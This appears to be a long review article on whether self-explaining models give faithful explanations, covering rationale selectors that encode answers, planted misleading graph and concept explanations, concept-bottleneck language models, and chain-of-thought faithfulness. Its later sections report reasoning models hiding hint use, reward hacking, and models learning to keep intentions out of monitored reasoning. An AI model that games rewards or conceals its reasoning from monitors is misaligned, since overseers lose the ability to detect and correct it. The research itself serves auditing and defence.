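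Computing time is another obstacle. Hu and colleagues describe their method as fast, at about 0.32 seconds per image, but that is the time to clean one noisy copy. They suggest using many copies and give 100,000 as an example, which would take almost nine hours per image at that speed. Kurek and colleagues used only two copies in their main tests, and the repair still made some methods more than ten times slower.

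### Attention in current language models

Large language models are also built on attention, but they have no single set of weights to display. GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 sets of weights for every word it processes. One version of Meta's LLaMA-3.2 has 28 layers with 24 heads each, or 672 sets. Anyone who displays "the attention" of such a model has to choose some of these sets or average them, and the gap between 13.9% and 99.7% in BERT shows how much that choice can matter.

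The review *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still calls it an open research question whether attention can serve as an explanation, and notes that attention patterns become harder to interpret in deeper layers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) goes further and classes attention maps as post-hoc explanations. On this view, the maps can suggest what a head does, but researchers must then test that hypothesis by changing the head and observing the effect on the output.

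*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) applies this kind of test to the language models GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2 and OPT. The researchers first checked that their intervention had redistributed 16% to 24% of the attention, then tested whether the model's behaviour changed in the predicted direction. Without the first check, unchanged behaviour could mean that the intervention had failed. The largest of these models has about 3.2 billion parameters, and all of them had ordinary training, so the experiment does not cover models whose developers trained the attention to mislead.

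## Selected excerpts that encode the answer

An attention model can use a word while giving it almost no weight. Select-then-predict models are meant to rule this out by deleting every word they don't display. One network, the selector, reads the whole text and keeps an excerpt, the rationale. A second network, the predictor, receives only the excerpt and gives the answer:

answer = predictor(h ⊙ x)

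Here x is the text, h is a mask with a 1 for each word the selector keeps and a 0 for every other word, and ⊙ blanks out the words marked 0. Developers usually train both networks together, rewarding right answers and penalising long excerpts. The predictor can't use words it doesn't receive, so the excerpt seems certain to be the reason for the answer.

But the selector takes the whole text as input. Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and every review contains a comma and a full stop. The selector classifies the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb." as positive and keeps only the comma. When it classifies a review as negative, it keeps only a full stop. The predictor learns that a comma means "positive" and a full stop means "negative". The model is then as accurate as the selector, and its excerpts are as short as possible.

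Every review contains a comma, so if half of all reviews are positive, a review with a comma has a 50% chance of being positive. If the selector *kept* the comma, the chance is close to 100%. All the information about whether the review is positive comes from the selector's choice, and the model doesn't show what that choice was based on.

### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, meaning one that carries information in a way its readers don't expect. A selector could also encode the answer without using punctuation. It could take its excerpt from the beginning of the text for one answer and from the end for another, or signal one answer by leaving out the evidence for all the others. Each of these excerpts is faithful by the usual standard, since it was provably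 the predictor's only input, but it is useless to a reader.

To look for such codes, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict the decisions of existing models from the mask, without any words. For a 2016 design by Lei and colleagues, their predictions were right 69.1% of the time on long film reviews, compared with 50% for guessing, and 41.4% of the time on news articles with four possible topics, compared with 25% for guessing. The excerpts' length and their counts of punctuation marks and capital letters predicted 57.8% of the film decisions, compared with 51.2% for the same measures from the full reviews.

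These models were trained in the ordinary way, so any code in them arose by accident. The two authors acknowledge that the predictors may not have used these signals. The signals could also have an innocent cause. If positive reviews tend to put their verdict in a particular place, the position of an honest excerpt will be informative too.

A dominant selector is harder to spot because its excerpts look sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short, using the word "disappointed". The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it wrongly classifies this one as negative. It has also learned to imitate excerpts marked by people, who would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so it selects "disappointed". The predictor then outputs "negative" based on that word. A reader would think the model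 had made an innocent mistake about "disappointed", yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an explanation must be faithful and must also work the way its readers assume. Readers might take an excerpt to be a summary made before the decision, or evidence supporting a decision already made. Select-then-predict models guarantee neither, because the selector may compute an answer internally and then choose whatever excerpt will lead the predictor to the same answer.

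### Deciding first and selecting afterwards

Their remedy, predict-select-verify, makes the early decision official:

1. The predictor answers from the full text.
2. The selector chooses an excerpt to support that answer.
3. The predictor reads the excerpt alone, and the excerpt counts only if the answer is the same.

The selector can no longer influence the answer. The model also avoids the loss of accuracy that is common in select-then-predict models. In the comparisons that Jacovi and Goldberg collected, those models made 0% to 199% more errors than similar models that read the full text.

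However, the excerpt is now only guaranteed to support the answer, not to contain everything the answer depended on. "Disappointed" would pass the check as long as the predictor classifies that word as negative, even if "Iran" had decided the answer. The excerpt may therefore omit the forbidden feature an auditor is looking for. The check also relies on the developer being honest, since a developer could train the predictor to answer "positive" to a lone comma, and the comma would then pass.

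Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, object that a text with most of its words blanked out is unlike ordinary text, so the predictor's answer may be arbitrary. They prefer selection before prediction, but only if people can understand the selector. They show why with an easily built model. An ordinary black-box classifier first classifies a review, and the selector then keeps the first word if the verdict is positive and the first two if it is negative. To make the excerpts look plausible, the selector can instead keep the three most positive or most negative words, depending on the verdict. The developer then trains a single network to imitate the classifier and selector together. The finished model looks like any other select-then-predict model, but its decisions still come from a black box.

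They then tested whether people can understand the selectors of two ordinarily trained models. The models sorted sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment, with accuracies of 47.3% and 43.3%, and kept about a quarter of the words. The researchers replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "piece" with "slice". People checked 100 replacements and judged that 91 preserved the sentiment, and that the same excerpt was still adequate in all 91.

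When replacing a word left the model's answer unchanged, it still changed the excerpt in 33.5% of cases for the more accurate model and 22.6% for the other. In the more accurate model, over 70% of the changes affected some word other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten examples of a model's selections, then tried to match excerpts to the original and altered versions of 20 more sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, compared with about 40 expected from guessing.

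None of this shows that the models used a code. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) points out that a prediction often has more than one correct explanation in terms of input features, so a selector that switches between two adequate excerpts isn't necessarily faulty. It also gives an example of a selector-predictor model that doesn't always select enough features to account for its answer. But erratic selection would make a code hard to find, because a reader couldn't tell it from noise.

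### Codes that appear in ordinary training

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues describe the clearest example of an accidental code in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021). They trained L2X, a method that learns a selector and a predictor together, on handwritten digits, and let the selector keep only one pixel of each image. The predictor identified 96.0% of the digits. No single pixel can distinguish ten digits that well, so the selector must have recognised the digit and signalled it through the pixel's position.

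To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues built an evaluator called EVAL-X. They trained it to predict the digit from images in which each pixel had an independent 50% chance of being hidden. Its training didn't include the selector's choices, so it can't learn the selector's code. Retraining a classifier on the selector's own excerpts, a common way to test explanations, would let the classifier learn the code too. The table compares each model's accuracy with EVAL-X's accuracy on the same excerpts.

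| Method | Model's accuracy | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The evaluator would almost never have seen an isolated pixel in training, so the 11.4% figure is a rough estimate, but the gap is far too large for this to matter much.

The proposed fix, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random excerpts, as the evaluator was trained, so the selector has to find pixels that are informative in themselves. The control, BASE-X, uses the same optimisation method but trains the selector and predictor together. The encoding therefore seems to come from the joint training.

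The same thing happened on chest X-rays, where the models had to say whether the heart was enlarged, a question with two possible answers. L2X was right 75.0% of the time, but the evaluator was right only 54.0% of the time from L2X's excerpts. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the excerpts contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

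Jethani and colleagues also prove that a code can be the best solution under the usual training objective. If the input fully determines the answer, and there are at least as many features as possible answers, a model penalised for each selected feature does best by selecting at most one. An excerpt that shows the real evidence may need several words, so it incurs a larger penalty than a single comma that encodes the answer. Developers penalise long excerpts to make explanations easier to read, but the penalty also favours codes.

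A selector can also hide a feature by using it only to decide which other features to show. Suppose a heart-damage marker in the blood determines whether a prediction of death should rely on a heart scan or a chest X-ray. The selector can use the marker to choose which scan to pass to the predictor. The predictor can then apply the right rule based on the type of scan, so the marker never appears in the explanation. In three artificial data sets with such a feature, REAL-X always showed it, while the jointly trained methods did so between 24% and 62% of the time. A developer could presumably hide a patient's sex in the same way, though Jethani and colleagues did not test this.

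Later researchers have tried to define encoding more precisely. According to a 2026 review by Azzolin and colleagues, Hsia and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can pass this kind of evaluation with meaningless excerpts. Puli and colleagues then added a second measure, which estimates how much the mask itself reveals about the right answer.

### A hostile second selector

Another approach is to add a hostile selector that exploits any code. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) calls the predictor Arthur, the ordinary selector Merlin and the hostile selector Morgana. Morgana picks an excerpt from the same input to make Arthur give the wrong answer. Arthur doesn't know which selector sent the excerpt, and may answer "don't know".

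Morgana can break the punctuation code by sending the full stop from a positive review, which makes Arthur answer "negative". Arthur can prevent this only by answering "don't know" to lone punctuation marks, but then Merlin can't use the code either. For a positive review, Merlin has to send something that Morgana can't find in a negative one, such as "superb".

The guarantee uses two error rates that anyone can measure on test data. The completeness error ε_c is how often Arthur fails to give the right answer to Merlin's excerpts. The soundness error ε_s is how often Morgana gets Arthur to give the wrong one. Both are for the worse of two classes. What the reader wants to know is the precision of Merlin's excerpts, which is the average probability that another input containing the same excerpt belongs to the same class. For the comma it is 50%. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

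precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − rε_s / (1 − ε_c + rε_s/B)

B measures how unequal the classes are and is 1 if they are equally common. If both error rates are 5% and B and r are both 1, the precision is at least 90%. If r is 10 instead, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 61%.

The factor r is κ/α, and neither κ nor α is easy to establish. α compares Morgana's success at finding convincing excerpts with Merlin's. A weak Morgana makes a bad code look sound, so an auditor needs a Morgana at least as powerful as the developer's Merlin. If the data has at most a few dozen features, the auditor may be able to try every excerpt. For example, a census data set with 14 features has only 3,432 possible excerpts of seven features.

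κ measures a quirk of the data. Suppose one class consists of six pictures with a different fish in each, plus one picture of six fruits. The other class has six pictures with a different fruit in each, plus one picture of all six fish. Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. Each fish appears once in each class, so its precision is only 50%, but the code fails on only two of the 14 pictures. Here κ is 6, and the formula guarantees a precision of just 36%. Wäldchen and colleagues can't calculate κ for complex data. They assume that it is small, and conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find such a code even if one existed.

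They also tested a deliberate attack on the census data. They trained a model to "hire" only men, using excerpts of a single feature, and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin signalled the sex by sending "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so the model discriminated while displaying innocent-looking features. When the researchers required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to showing the person's sex. A heavier penalty made Merlin hide it again, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance.

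For this test, Wäldchen and colleagues had removed marital status and family relationship from the data, because both correlate strongly with sex. If the data included them, Merlin could use them to reveal the person's sex. The guarantee doesn't prevent this, since such features really are informative. The researchers leave it to society to decide whether using them is discrimination.

The theorem covers only two classes, and its bound was tested only on pairs of handwritten digits, where it was close to the measured precision for large excerpts but much too low for very small ones. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023) suggests that regulators could require commercial classifiers to score well on both completeness and soundness. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies the method to concepts, with Merlin and Morgana choosing which concept scores Arthur sees. Neither completeness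 nor soundness measures whether a score matches its concept's name, so leakage could remain.

### Graph networks that highlight irrelevant nodes

Some models work on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Like a select-then-predict model, a self-explaining graph network has an extractor, which scores each node's relevance, and a classifier, which predicts from the high-scoring part of the graph. The model displays that part as its explanation. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) found that these designs don't guarantee faithfulness, and *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) showed that a subgraph can reproduce the prediction and still be a counter-intuitive explanation.

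Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, prove that five such designs can achieve the best possible result on their training objectives with explanations that merely encode the answer. In their example, the network must decide whether a graph contains more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one irrelevant green node and one irrelevant violet node. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then highlights the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise, so the classifier only needs to read the highlighted node's colour.

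The researchers then planted such codes deliberately by adding a training term that rewards high scores for chosen nodes and low scores for all others. For text, the chosen nodes were the comma and the full stop. The table gives the results for GSAT, one of the three designs they attacked. The last column is an F1 score for how closely the displayed nodes matched the planted ones on correctly classified graphs, where 100% is a perfect match.

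| Task | Planted explanation | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, attacked | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More blue than red | green or violet node | 100.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| Handwritten digits | background patches | 94.7% | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| Molecules that cause mutations | hydrogen or carbon atoms | 80.6% | 79.6% | 95.0% |
| Sentiment of short texts | comma or full stop | 84.0% | 82.6% | 97.2% |

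The match was also at least 92% for the other designs, except for SMGNN on text (59%), where the test texts differed from the training texts.

Readers would soon become suspicious of a model that explains everything with punctuation. A more dangerous version of the attack produced explanations that matched what people would expect almost perfectly. The researchers coloured two corner patches of each digit image to indicate the right answer, and trained the networks to highlight only the digit. When they gave the patches the colours of another digit, accuracy fell from about 100% to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT. Blacking out the digit reduced accuracy to about 9%, so the networks needed both the digit and the colours but highlighted only the digit.

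This attack requires control of training, unlike the one in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024), which leaves the trained network unchanged and alters the graph so that a separate, post-hoc explainer gives a different explanation. A network can resist that kind of attack and still produce explanations that merely encode its answer. In the red and blue example, the explanation is stable but uninformative because the highlighted node changes only when the answer changes.

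Azzolin and colleagues propose a test called EST, which keeps the displayed nodes, randomly deletes other parts of the graph, and checks whether the answer changes. With 50 attempts per graph, it rejected between 48% and 100% of the planted explanations, depending on the task and design. Some older tests rejected almost none in certain cases. EST rejected at most 7% of explanations built to contain everything relevant. It can wrongly reject a faithful explanation if the deletions produce a graph unlike any the network was trained on.

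The same codes also appeared without being planted, in networks that the researchers had tuned to give small explanations. SMGNN classified 86.8% of the digits correctly while highlighting background patches, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. GSAT did better on the same task, with 94.7% accuracy and explanations that showed the digit, and EST rejected only 2.4% of them. On text, SMGNN did better. It highlighted emotional words, while GSAT highlighted the whole text, which passes the test but explains nothing.

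## Language models that display concepts or written reasoning

Most of the models spoofed so far were classifiers, which pick one answer from a short list. A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of around 100,000. A few developers have built language models that compute each token from named concepts or prototypes, or that have so few connections that people can trace them. Many more have trained their models to write out their reasoning before answering, and auditors of the most capable models usually get this text as the explanation.

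### Named concepts at the scale of a language model

Language-model researchers have only recently begun to treat concepts as part of a model's basic design, according to *From Found to Designed* (2026). Early concept bottlenecks for text covered narrow tasks. In 2025, for instance, Sun and colleagues sorted news with concepts such as sport, business and technology. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a bottleneck like this can discard information the task needs if no concept on the list captures it. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that some designs also have only one concept stage near the output, which leaves everything before that stage opaque.

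Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tried something much larger. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on 1.35 trillion tokens. It places a concept layer just before the output layer and works as follows:

1. A transformer reads the text and computes a hidden state h, a list of a few thousand numbers, for the position it has to fill.
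2. One small network scores about 33,000 named concepts, and another scores about 100,000 unnamed ones that the model has learned for itself. In the finished model, only the top 32 named and top 128 unnamed concepts count.
3. Every concept has its own list of numbers. The model adds these lists up, weighted by the scores, to get a named part k and an unnamed part u.
4. Whatever the concepts leave unexplained becomes the residual, ε = h − k − u.
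5. The output layer gives each possible token y a score, using that token's weights W_y:

score of y = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

The display can therefore list exactly how many points each concept contributed to a word. Madsen and colleagues claim only that certain questions about the model have exact answers, not that people can understand the whole model. The concept layer makes up about 4% of the parameters, and they expect its share to fall below 1% in the largest models. They present this as a small overhead, but it also means that nearly all of the computation happens outside the concept layer.

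It is hard to determine how much a concept layer reduces a model's performance. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the scores don't isolate the concept layer's effect. In a better test, which compared much smaller models with and without the layer, the effect was small and stayed constant as computing power increased. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while LLaMA3 8B averaged 55.4%. All of these models are small and weak by current standards, and nobody has published a comparison for frontier models.

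### The residual makes up the difference

The residual is h minus the two concept parts, so the sum of the three parts in the last step is always h. The output layer therefore receives the same numbers whatever the concept scores are.

Suppose the model gives a token a score of 10. The table shows three ways of reaching that total. The last column gives what Madsen and colleagues call concept contribution, which is the share of the total that comes from named and unnamed concepts together, ignoring plus and minus signs.

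| Version | Named concepts | Unnamed concepts | Residual | Score | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| Named concepts replaced | −2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 50% |
| Named and unnamed concepts replaced | −2 | 11 | 1 | 10 | 93% |

In the second row, someone replaced the named concepts with unsuitable ones. The model would still write exactly the same text, whereas ProtoViT lost some accuracy when cars replaced its birds. A reader could at least take the larger residual as a warning. In the third row, the unnamed concepts absorb the change instead of the residual. The measure is higher than in the original, even though the named concepts count against the token the model chose.

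Steerling-8B has a concept contribution of 87.6%. Because this figure combines named and unnamed concepts, readers can't tell from it how much of the text the named concepts account for.

An honest developer can make such mismatches unlikely. Madsen and colleagues randomly dropped parts of the residual during training, first at 10% and later at 30%, so the model had to learn to predict from the concepts. They also tried removing the residual, which would force everything through the concepts, but kept it because performance suffered too much. These measures would not constrain a developer who wanted a misleading display. Nobody seems to have published a concept swap, or any other test of deliberate manipulation, for Steerling-8B.

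### Do the concepts mean what their names say?

The concept names came from an automated process in which a language model tagged 44 million short passages, software grouped the tags into concepts, and another model labelled the training text with those concepts. To check the names, Madsen and colleagues showed people the words most typical of a concept and asked how well various names fitted. The automated names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. This is good evidence that the names suit the words, but the test did not measure what the model's own concept scores respond to.

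For that, they had a language model judge whether the tokens each concept promotes most strongly matched the concept's name. The average score was 3.77 out of 5. The test would catch a crude relabelling, such as a concept called "sports" that promotes cooking words. It would be much less likely to catch leakage, such as Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" score that also carries information about gender.

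Another way to test a concept is steering, which means pushing the hidden state in the concept's direction and checking whether the text changes. At first, roughly a third of the concepts never became active however hard the researchers pushed, a problem they associate with less frequent concepts. They then added training that rewarded the model for activating the injected concept and for producing words that express it. During this training, the average score for how strongly the concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

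That makes steering a better way to control the model, but weaker evidence of what normally shapes its text. The model responds to injected concepts partly because it was trained to, so a successful steering test doesn't show that the same concept shapes the text when nobody injects it.

### Prototypes for the next token

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adapts ProtoPNet's approach to text. Its model, PRISM, compares the hidden state with a bank of prototypes, keeps the few most similar ones, and adds up their contributions to each possible next token. In one example, the model continues a children's story in which something broken "can be fixed with a little", giving high probabilities to words including "help", "glue", "love" and "patience". A reader can see which prototypes favoured each word, along with training passages close to each prototype.

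The PRISM models have up to 1.6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 50 billion tokens. On average, they either beat comparable ordinary models or stayed within 2.5 percentage points of them. Any loss in performance was therefore small, though at a scale far below that of current commercial models.

PRISM has no projection step, so the attack that turned birds into cars doesn't apply in its original form. But PRISM has the same kind of residual as Steerling-8B, so its prototypes could also be replaced without changing the text. A developer might not even need to change the prototypes, because a separate language model names them using the tokens they promote and summaries of nearby passages, and the developer chooses the passages. Ley and colleagues describe these names as lightweight summaries for human readers, not as part of the model.

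Their experiments also suggest that a model can predict well without having good prototypes. By varying the training settings, they could make the prototypes much more specific and better grounded in real text, with little change in how well the model predicted. They could also add useful prototypes to an ordinary, already trained model, although training everything together produced the clearest ones. Baniecki and Biecek reached a similar conclusion from their adversarial work with car prototypes.

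As with Steerling-8B, nobody seems to have tested whether a developer could deliberately make PRISM's explanations misleading. The closest test of a prototype language model, on Prototype Transformer, used only ordinary paraphrases.

### Very sparse weights

Both of these models add a readable layer to the end of an opaque network. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole network easier to trace by training small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For a given task, they then removed every part of the network the task didn't need and studied what was left, which they call a circuit.

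One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the matching quotation mark. In the small circuit for this task, early parts detect the opening mark and whether it is single or double, and an attention head then copies that information to the end of the text. At the same level of general performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than Steerling-8B has.

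A sparse model has no separate list of concepts or prototypes for an attacker to swap, which rules out several of the attacks on classifiers. But researchers find a circuit by testing which parts matter on a chosen set of examples. A part that matters only when the input contains a secret trigger would look unnecessary on ordinary examples, so researchers would remove it before studying the rest. PIP-Net's prototypes had a similar blind spot. Nobody seems to have tested this by planting a backdoor in a weight-sparse transformer.

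### Written reasoning is only partly built in

A reasoning model writes a text, sometimes a very long one, and then gives its answer. Every token depends on the tokens before it, so the reasoning is one of the inputs to the answer. If x is the question and r is the reasoning, then

answer = model(x, r)

In a select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only the displayed excerpt. Here the model still has the full question when it answers, so it can work out the answer internally without relying on r. Madsen and colleagues make the related point that ordinary training doesn't tie the text of the reasoning to the computation that produces the answer.

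In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues tested how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The model depended heavily on its reasoning on some tasks and mostly ignored it on others. Larger and more capable models tended to produce less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

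Other researchers change the question instead. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models misleading cues, such as example questions whose correct answer was always "A", or a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The suggested answers reduced accuracy the most, by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

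Those models did not have the extensive training in reasoning that newer ones receive. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models with such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. When the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are nearly two years old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

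The same researchers trained a model in six settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and giving that answer earned the reward. The model learned to exploit the hint in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, even though nobody had penalised it for mentioning the hint. Written reasoning can therefore omit the real basis of an answer without any pressure to do so, just as García-Cuesta and colleagues' digit prototypes became misleading in ordinary training.

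### When the task needs the reasoning

These hints are a hard test but in one sense an unfair one, because following a professor's suggestion takes almost no work and a model can do it without writing anything down. In a long calculation, a model has to store intermediate results in the text and read them back, because the network can perform only a limited number of steps for each token.

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, bases its argument on the difference between reasoning that rationalises an answer and reasoning that computes it. When the researchers repeated earlier experiments but made the unwanted behaviour difficult enough to require written reasoning, the models exposed what they were doing. The models could learn to obscure it, but only with considerable help. METR, an independent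 evaluator of AI systems, also found in 2025 that written reasoning was far more informative about hints too complex to use without it.

The limit on how much a model can compute before it writes anything is somewhat reassuring to an auditor who is worried about elaborate misconduct, such as a multi-step plan to disable a safeguard. It is much less reassuring to an auditor who wants to know whether a model used an applicant's gender, because that takes a single step, and the hint experiments suggest that the model may well omit it from its written reasoning. A more capable model may also be able to compute more before it writes.

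There is also direct evidence that the text helps people catch misbehaviour. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, tested whether one language model could detect reward hacking by reading the reasoning of another that was writing code. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. The paper reports that a monitor that read the reasoning could be far more effective than one that had only the actions and outputs. GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini even though o3-mini was more capable.

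An incomplete explanation can still be useful to a monitor, which only has to find a warning sign often enough. But someone who reads the reasoning to confirm that a decision was lawful needs it to include everything important.

### An accidental penalty on the reasoning

If a monitor can find reward hacking in a model's reasoning, a developer might be tempted to penalise the model whenever the monitor finds it. Google did something like this by mistake in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

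The details come from a passage of the safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. It was a small run, "not part of any production model", and it produced these changes:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

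The second row suggests that the problem was getting worse, but someone who tracked only the first would have concluded that it was going away.

As a rough calculation, if the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, every 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about 10%, from 888 to about 801. The 61% drop in hacking-related words is much larger than the decline in disclosure, probably because the model also described its hacks in milder terms.

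In a comparable Google run, the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that assigned rewards, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop, although two small runs aren't enough to tell how large the effect would be in a full-sized model. After the penalty, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks, so a monitor would have kept much of its value.

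### The same structure as the attention penalty

Pruthi and colleagues' penalty on attention to gender words worked in much the same way. In both cases, training still rewarded the result but also penalised a visible sign of how the model reached it, and the easiest response was to change what was visible. The text classifiers kept using gender while their attention to gender words nearly vanished, and Google's model kept taking shortcuts while writing less about them.

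The attention penalty was deliberate and acted directly on the displayed numbers, whereas Google's was accidental and less direct, and it left most hacks visible. A classifier can also move its attention elsewhere with little loss in performance, but a reasoning model may need its text to solve the task. That probably limits how much useful information a penalty can remove from the text, at least on difficult problems.

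The OpenAI researchers found that adding the monitor's verdict to the training reward made their agents more capable and better aligned when they optimised only lightly. With stronger optimisation, the agents learned to keep their intentions out of the text and still hacked at a significant rate. A developer can't easily tell when optimisation has become too strong, because the monitor that would normally reveal the hacking no longer detects it.

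This is the main reason developers give for leaving the reasoning alone. Google cites its accidental run to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes there. The developer gives up a possible improvement in behaviour to keep a warning system that works even if no one knows in advance what to look for. Following the policy also takes care, since Google's penalty affected the reasoning unintentionally.

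The hint experiments show that the text can be unfaithful even when it isn't penalised. A model can also still shape what it writes. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control their written reasoning. Nobody had measured this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist.

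## Checks and guarantees that go beyond the displayed explanation

Turpin and colleagues measured how misleading cues affected language models by changing the questions and comparing the answers, rather than by reading the models' reasoning. An auditor can test any self-explaining model in a similar way, and more access to the model allows more informative tests.

| Access | Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
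|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Change a detail that should not matter | Shortcuts and forbidden features that the auditor suspects | Backdoors with an unknown trigger |
| Queries | Remove a feature that the model supposedly ignores | Hidden use of that feature | Use of other features that correlate with it |
| Parameters | Set the concepts by hand | Leakage | Leakage in models trained to respond well to corrections |
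| Parameters | Delete the displayed reasons | Displays that omit much of the evidence | Excerpts that encode the answer |
| Parameters and training data | Recompute the prototypes | Substituted prototypes | What a prototype actually responds to |
| Training records | Check the data and the objective | Poisoned labels and penalties on the display | Misleading explanations that arise by accident |

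### Tests that need only queries

An auditor who can only send inputs and read the results might replace "she" with "he" in a biography. If the predicted occupation changes, the model used gender, even if the displayed explanation shows little attention on those words. If the prediction stays the same, the auditor learns much less, because the rest of a biography is usually enough to identify the occupation. If a swap changed the answer for 2% of biographies, the auditor would need to test about 150 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. Fewer might be enough if the developer also reveals how confident the model is in each answer.

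Removing every gender word is a blunter version of this test. A drop in accuracy suggests that the model used those words, but the gaps left in the text could also lower the accuracy of a model that ignored gender. To rule this out, the auditor can remove the same number of neutral words and compare the results. Stable accuracy doesn't prove that the model ignores gender, because it may infer the person's sex from something else, such as marital status.

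Customers are less able than auditors to check a model's explanations. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that checking explanations for consistency takes more queries than an individual loan applicant can make. A bank that keeps its model secret could also use one model to make decisions and another to explain them.

### Tests that need the model's parameters

An auditor with access to a CBM's parameters can replace its predicted concepts with the true concept labels and recompute the answers. If the output layer relies on what the concepts mean, accuracy should not fall. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses this comparison to check for leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that a leaking model can do worse after the replacement because the true labels supply only the intended information.

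That paper also measures leakage as how far a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor that has only the true concepts. By this measure, leakage accounted for more than 15 percentage points of the CBM's accuracy in Mahinpei and colleagues' missing-concept experiment.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test for hidden information in a model's concept scores. The auditor takes the concepts least related to the answer and trains two simple classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true labels for these concepts and one from the model's scores for them. If the scores predict the answer much better than the labels do, they carry hidden information.

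Parisini and colleagues call performance under corrections the only robust indicator of whether a CBM is interpretable. However, a model can also perform well under corrections because of how it was trained. Concept embedding models receive true concept values at random during training so that they respond well to corrections, and Parisini and colleagues found that this creates a further kind of leakage.

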